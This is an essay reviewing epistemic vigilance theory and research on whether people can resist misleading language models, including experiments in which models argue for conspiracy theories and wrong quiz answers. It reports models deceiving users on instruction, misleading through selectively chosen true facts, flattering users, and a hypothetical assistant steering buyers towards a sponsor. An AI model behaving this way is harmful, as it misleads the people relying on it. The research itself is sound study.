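# Epistemic Vigilance and Misleading AI Communicators

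## What epistemic vigilance is and how it is supposed to work

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms people use to assess the risk of being misinformed by others. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that all humans have such mechanisms and that they evolved alongside human communication. Co-author Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, later built on the paper to argue that people are generally hard to fool. The theory is about communication between humans, but it has a second use now that people also get information from language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. These models can mislead users because someone has instructed them to, because of an incentive the user does not know about, or by mistake. How much vigilance could protect users depends first on how well it works between people, a question on which psychologists and philosophers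 disagree.

### Why listeners would need it

A listener wants information that is true and relevant, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best to say whatever will produce it, true or not. These aims coincide when parents teach their children or when people carry out a task together, but people also talk a great deal to others whose interests differ from theirs. Sperber and colleagues worry less about honest error than about deception. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we do not, so relying on their competence, even blindly, might be a good policy. Deception, however, can reduce the gains from listening or turn them into losses.

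If listening had harmed listeners more than it helped them, they would have stopped, and speakers would have had nobody to influence. Yet humans communicate constantly. "Epistemic Vigilance" concludes from this that people must be able to calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average, and that this ability evolved together with the ability to communicate. The argument doesn't establish how finely listeners filter what they hear, and it fails if something other than their filtering keeps most speakers honest.

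Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust and is the opposite of blind trust. The paper's analogy is a crowded street, where pedestrians walk among strangers and trust them not to barge into anyone. They also monitor each other's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody looks distracted or aggressive. They can trust one another because they are all a little vigilant.

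A listener can filter claims only if she can understand them without accepting them. Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with a dinner party. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne, Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy thinks of Joan as an underpaid junior academic, but he takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because that would be relevant to him if he believed it. If he chose the reading that best fitted his own beliefs, he would take her to mean only that Joan has some money, which is true of nearly everyone and not worth saying. He has understood Barbara without yet deciding whether to believe her. Understanding thus requires a tentative "stance of trust", in which the listener works out what a claim would mean for her if it were true. She accepts the claim only if vigilance reveals no reason to doubt it.

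### Judging the source

Vigilance towards the source means judging whether a communicator has the information (competence) and means to share it (benevolence). Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. In one of the paper's examples, a friend can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judgements this precise take effort, so people often fall back on general impressions, which they form very fast. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that the paper describes, people rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This is good evidence that people look for trustworthiness at once, but the experiment didn't check whether the trusted faces belonged to trustworthy people.

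"Epistemic Vigilance" concedes that people are poor at detecting lies from behaviour. Even trained people do badly, including when the liars are three years old. But the paper claims that people adjust their trust to the topic, the speaker's likely motive and the situation. For example, a buyer can discount a dealer's praise of her own stock without reading the dealer's face.

Some of this ability appears early. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) tested children aged three to five, using puppets as the speakers. Three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind puppet over a mean one. But when the experimenters said that a puppet always told lies, three-year-olds tended to believe the puppet anyway, while four-year-olds inferred that the opposite of its claim was true. At around four, children also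 began to recognise a lie from the puppet's intention to deceive, and they kept improving over the next two years. Mascaro, Olivier Morin and Sperber later attributed the younger children's difficulty to optimistic expectations about communication.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, objected that the experimenters had told the children beforehand which puppet was mean or lying. The children could use a warning, but the studies give no sign that they could have identified the liar themselves. The objection is fair, but the studies are still relevant to the narrower claim that people take a speaker's known motives into account.

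### Judging the claim

Vigilance towards the content means judging whether a claim is believable, whoever makes it. A few claims refute themselves, like "I am mute" said aloud. Most can only be judged against what the listener already believes, but nobody can search their whole memory for every sentence. Sperber and colleagues propose that understanding a sentence already brings a small set of related beliefs to mind, and that the listener can test the sentence against them with little extra effort. They call this coherence checking, and Mercier later calls it plausibility checking.

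What happens when a claim and a belief collide depends on how much the listener trusts the source and how firmly she holds the belief:

- If she has no confidence in the source, she rejects the claim. A drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, and she walks on.
- If the source is authoritative and her own belief is weak, she corrects the belief. Gil looks to be in his early twenties, but he says he is 29, and he should know.
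- If she is confident of both, something has to give, and it is not obvious what. She believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom she trusts, tells her that Gil is only 22.

Suppose a listener believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy says he is 22. The two claims conflict only because the listener also believes that medical training takes many years, and that belief is too well entrenched to give up. So the listener must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. "Epistemic Vigilance" predicts that people will make the smallest revision that restores coherence and, where no option is clearly better, will stop and decide consciously.

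Coherence checking protects a listener's existing beliefs, whether true or false, so a true claim that contradicts a false belief meets the same resistance as a lie would. If the listener has no relevant beliefs, there is nothing to check the claim against.

A speaker who expects listeners to doubt a claim can offer reasons to believe it. For example, Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he has one, but she says only that Steve has been paying a lot of visits to New York. Andy can accept that Steve made the visits and judge for himself whether they suggest a girlfriend, without taking Barbara's word for it. Mercier and Sperber hold that the main function of reasoning is to let speakers produce arguments that convince vigilant listeners, and to let listeners evaluate those arguments so that they are convinced only when they should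 be. The theory would explain why people are so partial when they reason alone, since someone trying to persuade looks for reasons on her own side. This partiality divides the labour efficiently when people disagree and want the right answer, but it pushes people who already agree towards more extreme versions of their views.

A listener can learn from the arguments of someone she does not trust if she is able to assess them, but often she is not. PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, a page from a research project on trust in experts, reports Sperber's view that an argument the audience cannot follow, as commonly happens when experts speak, can still impress, seduce or intimidate them.

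### Whether belief comes first

On the 2010 account, vigilance begins at the same time as comprehension. Two decades earlier, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert had argued that people first believe what they understand and only later, if at all, doubt it. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) contrasts Descartes's view that the mind holds an idea neutrally before judging it true or false with Spinoza's view that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and rejecting it takes a further step. The paper compares the two kinds of mind to libraries. Descartes's library puts red tags on novels and blue tags on factual books, so an untagged book is one that nobody has read yet. Spinoza's library tags only the novels, so a new novel passes for fact until the librarian tags it. Given enough time, both librarians will classify every book alike, so telling the systems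 apart requires interrupting their work.

In the experiment, thirty-five students read nonsense statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which they believed were about Hopi words. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. In the test that followed, this interruption did not make students less accurate on true statements. They identified 55% correctly without it and 58% with it. For false statements, accuracy fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that students called true rose from about a fifth to a third. A general habit of guessing "true" does not explain this, because students guessed "false" more often for statements they had never seen. Spinoza's model predicts this difference between true and false statements, although each student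 saw only two interrupted false statements.

Sperber and colleagues reply that listeners had no reason to spend effort checking the statements in Gilbert's experiments, because nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor. They point to similar experiments, published by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov in 2005, that used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father." Participants did not automatically accept these statements.

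*You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) tested whether prior beliefs help people reject false claims. Its 36 students studied real-world claims, some on subjects about which students hold firm beliefs ("Soft soap is edible") and others on subjects about which they don't ("Tooth paste contains sulfur"), again with a distracting tone on half the trials. When beliefs were weak, distraction cut later accuracy on false claims from 55% to 45%, much as Gilbert would expect. When beliefs were firm, accuracy on false claims fell from 83% to 79%, just short of a statistically significant drop. In a further experiment, people judged only whether words were spelled correctly, yet they had more trouble answering "yes" when the word appeared in a false sentence, which suggests that people check claims without meaning to. Ruth Mayo's later review, *Knowledge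 and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, gathers more evidence of such spontaneous rejection.

So people do not accept everything they understand. Gilbert's finding still holds for distracted listeners with no relevant knowledge, which is not rare, because people mostly ask others about things they don't know.

### Honest speakers or vigilant hearers

Michaelian disputes the evolutionary argument. He grants that people watch for deception but denies that they detect much of it. Across many experiments, people asked to say whether a speaker is lying are right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that examined gaze, five found that liars avert their eyes more, six found that truth-tellers do, and 35 found no relation.

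The communication researcher Timothy Levine offers an explanation, which Michaelian adopts, for why that 54% is so oddly stable. If a true-or-false test has 100 questions, ten so easy that everyone gets them right and 90 so hard that everyone must guess, the average score will be 55, with little difference between strong and weak students. Lie detection would produce the same pattern if everyone could spot a few liars but could only guess about the rest. That would also explain why training helps so little and why police officers do no better than other people.

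Michaelian argues that testimony can be reliable even if hearers cannot catch liars, because most speakers are honest most of the time. Lying takes effort and carries risks. A liar must invent a coherent story, hold back the truth, and watch both her own behaviour and the listener's. She may also feel guilty, and she risks her reputation. On this view, lies are rare enough that hearers can sensibly accept what people say by default and scrutinise it deliberately only when something looks odd. In *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, Sperber (2013) replied that speakers' honesty is to a large extent an effect of hearers' vigilance.

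This disagreement is partly about what "vigilance" means. On Michaelian's account, speakers fear for their reputations, which makes sense only if hearers sometimes discover lies later and hold them against the speaker. He doesn't call this vigilance because he reserves the term for catching deception as it happens. On the 2010 definition, however, lowering one's trust in a speaker who has proved unreliable is a central case of vigilance. The mental effort of lying is a separate matter, because it would restrain speakers even if hearers never checked anything. Neither side has measured how much of human honesty this effort explains. The answer would matter a great deal for any speaker who can lie without effort and has no reputation to lose.

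The 54% figure is also weaker evidence than Michaelian wants. In the typical experiment, people watch videotaped statements by strangers, so they lack most of what Sperber and colleagues (2010) say listeners rely on, such as a known motive or a track record. Michaelian's partial answer is that people are no better at catching lies told by those close to them. Still, the figure mainly measures how well people read demeanour, which Sperber and colleagues' account never relied on. But they have no comparable figure showing that calibrating trust to motive and topic works well.

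Levine has since developed a full rival account, truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty unless something prompts them to suspect a lie. He considers this presumption highly adaptive because most communication is honest, and accepts that it leaves people open to occasional deceit. The presumption is also hard to overcome. In his first deception experiment, as a graduate student, Levine made some participants highly suspicious, and they still leaned towards believing what they heard.

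Truth-default theory and the vigilance account both expect people to believe most of what they hear, but they disagree about whether listeners check all the time or only once something makes them suspicious. Sperber and colleagues ask how a listener who isn't checking could recognise when to start. Michaelian thinks the ordinary attention needed to follow someone's speech is enough to notice that he has suddenly become very nervous. If the default view is right, listeners don't check the claims of a liar who triggers no suspicion. On the vigilance account, they check even a perfectly composed liar's claims against their background beliefs and their sense of what he stands to gain.

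### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) disputes a scholarly tradition, running from ancient Greece through Marxism to some modern social psychology, that portrays people as inclined to accept harmful messages out of undue deference. Mercier extended the argument in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, which renamed the mechanisms of epistemic vigilance "open vigilance" to stress that they let good information in as well as keep bad information out. He argues in the book that mass persuasion mostly fails. Flyers and automated calls have a net effect close to zero on presidential elections, and Nazi propaganda barely persuaded the Germans exposed to it. People go wrong more often by rejecting good information, for instance about vaccines or climate change, than by accepting bad information. When a false belief does spread widely, it is usually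 because it fits an intuition people already had. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (Mercier, 2021) restates the position that open vigilance leads people to reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs.

He allows that the modern world strains these mechanisms, since people now judge distant events and often don't know where a claim originated. Advertising is another awkward case. Many brands of toothpaste or detergent are practically identical, so a buyer can switch brands because of an appealing advertisement without being gullible. She loses nothing by switching, and the company profits greatly. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that responding to such nudges does not make people gullible, but adds that it gives others a chance to manipulate them.

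Arguments about gullibility often confuse how much people accept with how well they tell true claims from false ones, which is called discernment. Suppose a reader meets 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and accepts 72 of the true and 6 of the false. Her acceptance rates are 90% and 30%, a gap of 60 percentage points. A warier reader accepts 36 of the true claims and 3 of the false, or 45% and 15%, a gap of only 30 points. He accepts three fewer falsehoods than she does, but also 36 fewer truths, and the share of accepted claims that are false is one in thirteen for both readers. He could have got the same result by discarding a random half of the claims she accepted. This is blanket distrust, which lowers acceptance of everything without improving discernment. A reader who accepted 72 true claims and 3 false ones would show better discernment than either of them.

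The distinction exposes a gap in Mercier's case. The failure of propaganda and campaign flyers shows that people accept little of what strangers tell them, but propaganda would also fail if people ignored every message, good or bad. His evidence that people can tell good messages from bad has to come from the experiments on how they weigh sources and plausibility. And if people more often err by rejecting what is true than by accepting what is false, a general warning to be more suspicious could easily leave them worse informed.

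In her review of the book, Harkness (2020) cites experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the participants most inclined to trust others were also the best at judging who deserved it. Her explanation is that people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes being let down, and that habitually suspicious people miss these lessons. The causation could also run the other way, since people who judge others well can trust more of them with less risk.

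## Arguments over whether vigilance works on language models

A language model can mislead people because it was instructed to, because of a hidden incentive, or by mistake, and each case tests their vigilance differently. When someone instructs it to argue for something false, as researchers did with GPT-4o in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a listener who checks its claims has some chance of resisting. A shopping assistant told by its operator to favour a sponsor's headphones can steer buyers without saying anything false, so they have to suspect a motive. When a model is confidently mistaken, there is no motive for listeners to detect.

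Models vary greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so a model can have a high guessing rate and still give few wrong answers. For example, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on five of the other ten has a guessing rate of 50%, but only five of its answers are wrong.

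The reliability of an AI answer also depends on the question and the tools the model has. In December 2026, a neuropsychologist said on French television that an AI answer had a strong chance of being false. Imperatrice (2026), in *Sur LCP, cette neuropsychologue nous explique qu'une réponse d'IA*, objected that this claim didn't account for what the user had asked, which model answered and what tools it had. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites two recent checks. In one, a frontier model that drafted research proposals without grounding them in the literature fabricated 44.5% of its references. In the other, physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe.

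### The case for reassurance

Mercier thinks the fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) answered three of them, about quantity, quality and personalisation. On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average internet user sees few of them, and a small, vocal group reads most of them. Conspiracy theories are easy to find everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries.

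Producers of misinformation could already make it look more professional without AI, but often didn't. AI can also improve reliable news, which makes up most of what people read. For misinformation to benefit more overall, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content. Personalised misinformation still has to reach people, which is the expensive part of a campaign, and tailored political advertising has small effects at best. The paper adds that language models hold no direct information about their users, but this is less true now that chatbots have memory features.

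Simon and his co-authors set aside a fourth worry, chatbots' own errors, because these depend so much on the version and the context. They grant that some of these tools will probably mislead people with low online literacy. In a footnote, they also exclude chatbots that befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation, which seemed entirely speculative in 2023. Altay has since discussed how chatbots compare with human sources. The discussion on a January 2026 episode of the podcast Conspicuous Cognition covered whether ChatGPT is more accurate and less biased than typical voters, politicians and pundits. If it is, someone who trusts it too much could still be better informed than someone who trusts pundits.

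In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Mercier was blunter: "I don't think we should worry." His main reason was that attention is the limiting factor. Hiring someone to write an op-ed costs a few thousand dollars, he said, but getting more than a few hundred people on Facebook to read it costs a lot of money. Even if an AI wrote more persuasive books than any human author, hardly anyone would read them. Mercier conceded that any persuasive power AI adds will come from personalisation. He thought the philosopher Peter Singer would probably change more minds by talking to each of his readers, because he could answer objections that his books leave out. But Mercier doubted that this could scale, since people don't have the time. He also said he didn't know much about language models, so he might be underestimating them.

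The attention argument works well for unsolicited propaganda. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with chatbots and $100 with traditional methods, but that traditional methods still scale better. The argument is much weaker for chatbots that people choose to consult. Someone who asks a chatbot which pension to choose has already given it her attention. She also gets a personal exchange in which the chatbot can answer every objection, which Mercier thought was hard to scale. His case therefore gives little reassurance about hidden incentives and confident errors in assistants that people already use.

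### The case for worry

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, accepts Mercier's evidence that people resist persuasion, but suspects that language models present cues that human vigilance isn't calibrated to judge, which he calls "honest non-signals". In his view, a model's fluency, warmth and lack of self-interest are real, so the user has no pretence to detect. But these traits don't indicate what they would in a person, for whom they are hard to produce.

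People already discount some claims, such as an advertiser's superlatives, because they can see that anyone could make them and that the advertiser wants their money. A chatbot's answer seems to reflect expertise and effort, fits the user's exact question, and comes with no visible motive. Since vigilance is a search for reasons to doubt, a user who finds none accepts the answer by default. Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, and he limits it to systems designed to be helpful. A chatbot with a hidden incentive would look just as disinterested.

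Kubsch disputes the basis for Mercier's confidence. He thinks Mercier is right about human speakers, because a confident person risks their reputation, has interests that listeners can weigh, and faces consequences over time for being wrong. But developers train models to give answers that readers prefer, so the models sound like trustworthy speakers without being accountable. On this account, people's vigilance still works, but the cues it relies on no longer indicate trustworthiness. Mercier can't easily dismiss this argument, because he told 80,000 Hours that what matters in the end is whose reputation suffers if a claim turns out to be false. He was explaining why people could go on trusting newspapers in a world full of AI-generated content, but often no newspaper's reputation depends on a chatbot's answer.

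Kubsch adds that users who find no real speaker behind an answer will imagine one from its tone and vocabulary. A reader who thinks of science as certain and technical imagines an expert, while one whose community has been harmed by science may imagine someone they distrust. Either reader can then accept or reject the claim based on the imagined speaker, before examining the claim itself.

### What each cue is worth

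A person who speaks fluently about a hard subject has usually thought about it, but a language model writes fluently about everything, including things it has made up. Maynard cites experiments in which fluency made statements seem truer even to people who knew better, and explicit warnings did not remove the effect. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that AI text may also get past people's checks on content by imitating legitimate scientific writing.

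A person's confidence is informative because overconfidence damages credibility once errors are exposed. Kubsch describes research in which people preferred a confident source until it was caught in an error, and then switched to the source whose confidence matched its accuracy. A language model can sound equally sure whether its training data on a topic were rich or sparse. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to this advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made them decline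 more often, though still far less than people without AI. Incentives can therefore make people more careful, but the questions were deliberately unfavourable to the AI, so the results don't show how much harm advice does when it is usually right.

Benevolence is harder to judge. Human warmth takes time and attention, so it is some evidence about the person offering it, but a chatbot can be warm to everyone without spending either. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which users trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. Training can also reward flattery. Maynard cites a 2024 study in which human evaluators sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

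A model's apparent neutrality may appeal most to people who distrust other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often. The sample was small, and the study did not test whether students would believe a misleading answer. Although a model earns no commission, the company that runs it may have a financial interest in its answers.

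The comparison is less one-sided for track records. A user remembers only some of a chatbot's past answers and never learns that many of them were wrong. A correct answer to one question can also be weak evidence about the next. Image-reading models, for instance, may describe one picture correctly and fail on another that looks identical to a human. However, outsiders can put thousands of questions to a model and publish the results, which nobody does with a friend or a family doctor. These results are useful only to users who look them up. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports one such test, in which users kept repeating a false claim, which led seven models to affirm it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim.

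Checking for coherence carries over better to language models because it doesn't require knowing anything about the speaker, though the listener still needs relevant beliefs. Kubsch imagines a student asking an AI why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. If the AI answers that each bounce uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject the answer. The AI might instead cite the work-energy theorem and claim that gravity dissipates some of the ball's energy on the way up. To catch this error, the student must realise that gravity returns the same energy on the way down, so the loss must happen when the ball hits the floor. If she can't work that out, Kubsch would have her leave the question open or ask someone else, rather than accept the answer because it uses technical terms.

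A sound argument is equally sound from a person or a machine. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with a model weakened false beliefs whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI. But most arguments about the world depend on facts that the listener can't verify on the spot. If the model has invented a statistic, she may follow every step of the argument correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

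### Whether trusting a model can give knowledge

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) argues that nobody should simply take a model's word for anything, even if it is usually right. He holds that an informant deserves the kind of trust we place in people only if she says what she believes. He borrows the example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she says, but would feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. Pritchard argues that generative AI does not understand its output and so cannot believe it, which makes it no more a candidate for this kind of trust than a thermometer. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree with him about whether AI understands its output.

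People also trust devices, and Pritchard argues that this requires the device to be safe, meaning that it could not easily fail. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is still unsafe if a design flaw means it nearly fails on every jump. Knowledge also requires safety. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it until she reads the result in a respected newspaper. Pritchard considers generative AI unsafe because, although its answers are mostly accurate, it is indifferent to truth and could easily produce a false one. Trusting it alone therefore cannot give knowledge, although using it and checking the answer can.

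This verdict seems too sweeping for generative AI as a whole. Whether an answer could easily have been false depends on the question and the model, and the guessing rates alone range from 4% to 59%. Part of Pritchard's evidence that models are indifferent to accuracy is that they usually retract a false statement as soon as the user objects. That does suggest carelessness, but it also gives users an easy way to find some errors. His advice to stay alert and check is a call for vigilance, and it leaves open whether people without expertise can exercise it.

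### Learning and reputation

Maynard concedes that people learn a good deal of their vigilance, which could undermine much of his own hypothesis. People became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, far too quickly for evolution to be the cause. Users might likewise learn that a chatbot's polish is no guide to its accuracy. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford replies similarly to pessimists that if made-up facts corrupt the models, people will come to trust them less.

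But learning needs feedback, which users don't always get. A traveller given a wrong train time finds out at the station, but if she is given a wrong explanation of the First World War, she may never find out. Maynard expects vigilance to work best when users have been warned, know the subject, face high stakes, compare several sources or repeatedly see the model fail. He also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice problems and are good at justifying what they already believe. Their experience with AI could equally make them better judges of it.

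Kubsch's argument about reputation needs a similar qualification. A model has nothing at stake in any particular claim, but its developer has a reputation and customers who can leave. How far this keeps the developer honest depends on what users find out. Sperber replied to Michaelian that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. If so, developers have good reason to eliminate errors that users catch, such as invented references, and much less reason to worry about the rest. Few users would notice a slight bias towards a sponsor's product, though exposing it could cause an expensive public scandal. A propagandist who uses a model anonymously has no reputation to lose.

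### Limits the theory already admits

Sperber and colleagues recognize that vigilance works less well in some settings than in others. If ten people believe something, their agreement is good evidence only if they reached the belief independently. Often they all got it from one source, and their reasons for trusting that source aren't independent either. People may notice this when two friends repeat the same gossip, but they tend to overlook it when information spreads through a whole population, and "Epistemic Vigilance" calls their vigilance in such cases "short-sighted". Reputations can grow in the same way, as people accept and pass on a good opinion of someone merely because it is common.

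Language models could make this problem worse. A patient might hear the same advice from a colleague, a website and a local newsletter and think it well confirmed, when all three got it from the same chatbot. The wording may not reveal the shared source. Checking with one more person doesn't help if that person asks the chatbot too.

"Epistemic Vigilance" (2010) also describes Google as a tool for assessing sources as well as finding them, since a page ranks higher when more sites, and more important ones, link to it. Most users know little about how the ranking works, but the paper argues that their trust isn't blind, because they adopted Google after seeing it succeed and rely on it only to decide which pages to look at first. It leaves to future research whether they then apply ordinary vigilance to those pages. A chatbot often removes the chance to do so by giving the user one finished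 answer instead of a list of pages by different authors. Citations restore some of that chance, but as Kubsch points out, an invented reference looks just like a real one.

Experiments could settle much of this dispute by answering four questions:

- Do false arguments persuade less than true ones? They should if people can judge a model's claims and arguments on their merits.
- Do the effects survive outside the laboratory, where nobody pays participants to keep reading? Mercier's attention argument predicts that they will shrink.
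- Do people notice hidden motives? If Maynard is right about apparent disinterest, a helpful answer will rarely make them look for one.
- Do warnings improve discernment, or do they produce only blanket distrust?

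## Studies of whether misleading AI changes what people believe

In several experiments, language models arguing for false conclusions have changed people's beliefs. A vigilant listener should also change her mind when she hears good reasons, so this alone doesn't show that vigilance failed. Comparing how much people are persuaded by arguments for true and false conclusions is a better test.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

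Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against each person's theory by answering the evidence they gave for it. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, and 12.3 points more in a second study. In the first study, the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true. The studies did not establish whether a model could promote falsehoods equally well.

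The same three researchers and several others then tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The first three experiments had appeared in January in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, and the fourth adds newer models. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants then rated it again. The experiments included no neutral conversations for comparison, because earlier studies had found that these barely change belief. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the chosen theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for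 something false.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
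| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when arguing for a theory and against it, and its standard safeguards made almost no difference. But large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

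Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but barely affected its ability to debunk them. In 15% of the conversations where it was meant to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect by selecting true facts that gave a misleading impression. For example, a model could make an unrelated plot sound plausible by accurately describing MK Ultra, a real secret CIA programme, and a listener who checked every claim would find no errors.

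The final experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories it was instructed to promote. Listeners' belief in those theories fell by 14 points, but this protection came from the model's developer rather than from their own vigilance.

Every participant who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the model might have lied, and talked to a second model that rebutted its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes and included an admission of deception. Someone misled outside an experiment may get neither a prompt correction nor an admission. Because the researchers corrected everyone, the experiments can't show how long a false belief would have lasted without a correction.

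People were more careful about what they would repeat. In the final experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while the three models that promoted conspiracy theories raised it by 4 to 9 points, none of which was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when sharing a claim, partly because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. That fits Sperber's view that vigilant audiences keep speakers honest, though writing a mock post carries no real risk.

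### Steering quiz-takers to wrong answers

Quiz questions have right answers, so researchers can directly measure how persuasion affects accuracy. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The human persuaders earned money when quiz-takers chose the answers they argued for. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

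People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

Claude's truthful persuasion raised quiz-takers' accuracy by 12 points, and its deception lowered it by 15. But people working alone were wrong on only 30% of the questions, so truthful persuasion had fewer answers to change. On balance, Claude corrected about 41% of the errors people would have made alone and made wrong about 22% of the answers they would have gotten right. For human persuaders, the figures were about 26% and 11%. By this measure, quiz-takers were about twice as resistant to falsehood as to truth with both Claude and human persuaders, most likely because many of them knew the answer.

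A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 83.6% when the model was truthful and fell to 57.8% when it was deceptive. DeepSeek misled people more often than human persuaders had, but the human figures came from the earlier experiment, which weakens the comparison.

The models also lost influence as the quiz went on, but human persuaders didn't. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the humans, and its lead shrank by about a point per question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz-takers followed Claude's later advice 60.5% of the time if they had stayed confident in a right answer despite its arguments, compared with 72.6% otherwise. This looks like vigilance towards the source: people noticed the model was wrong about something they knew and then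 trusted it less. However, the analysis was exploratory, and half of Claude's advice was deliberately wrong. A chatbot that misled users once in a hundred answers would give them far fewer chances to learn to distrust it. The quiz also took a single session, so it can't show whether people's distrust, or their belief in the wrong answers, lasted.

### What makes a model persuasive

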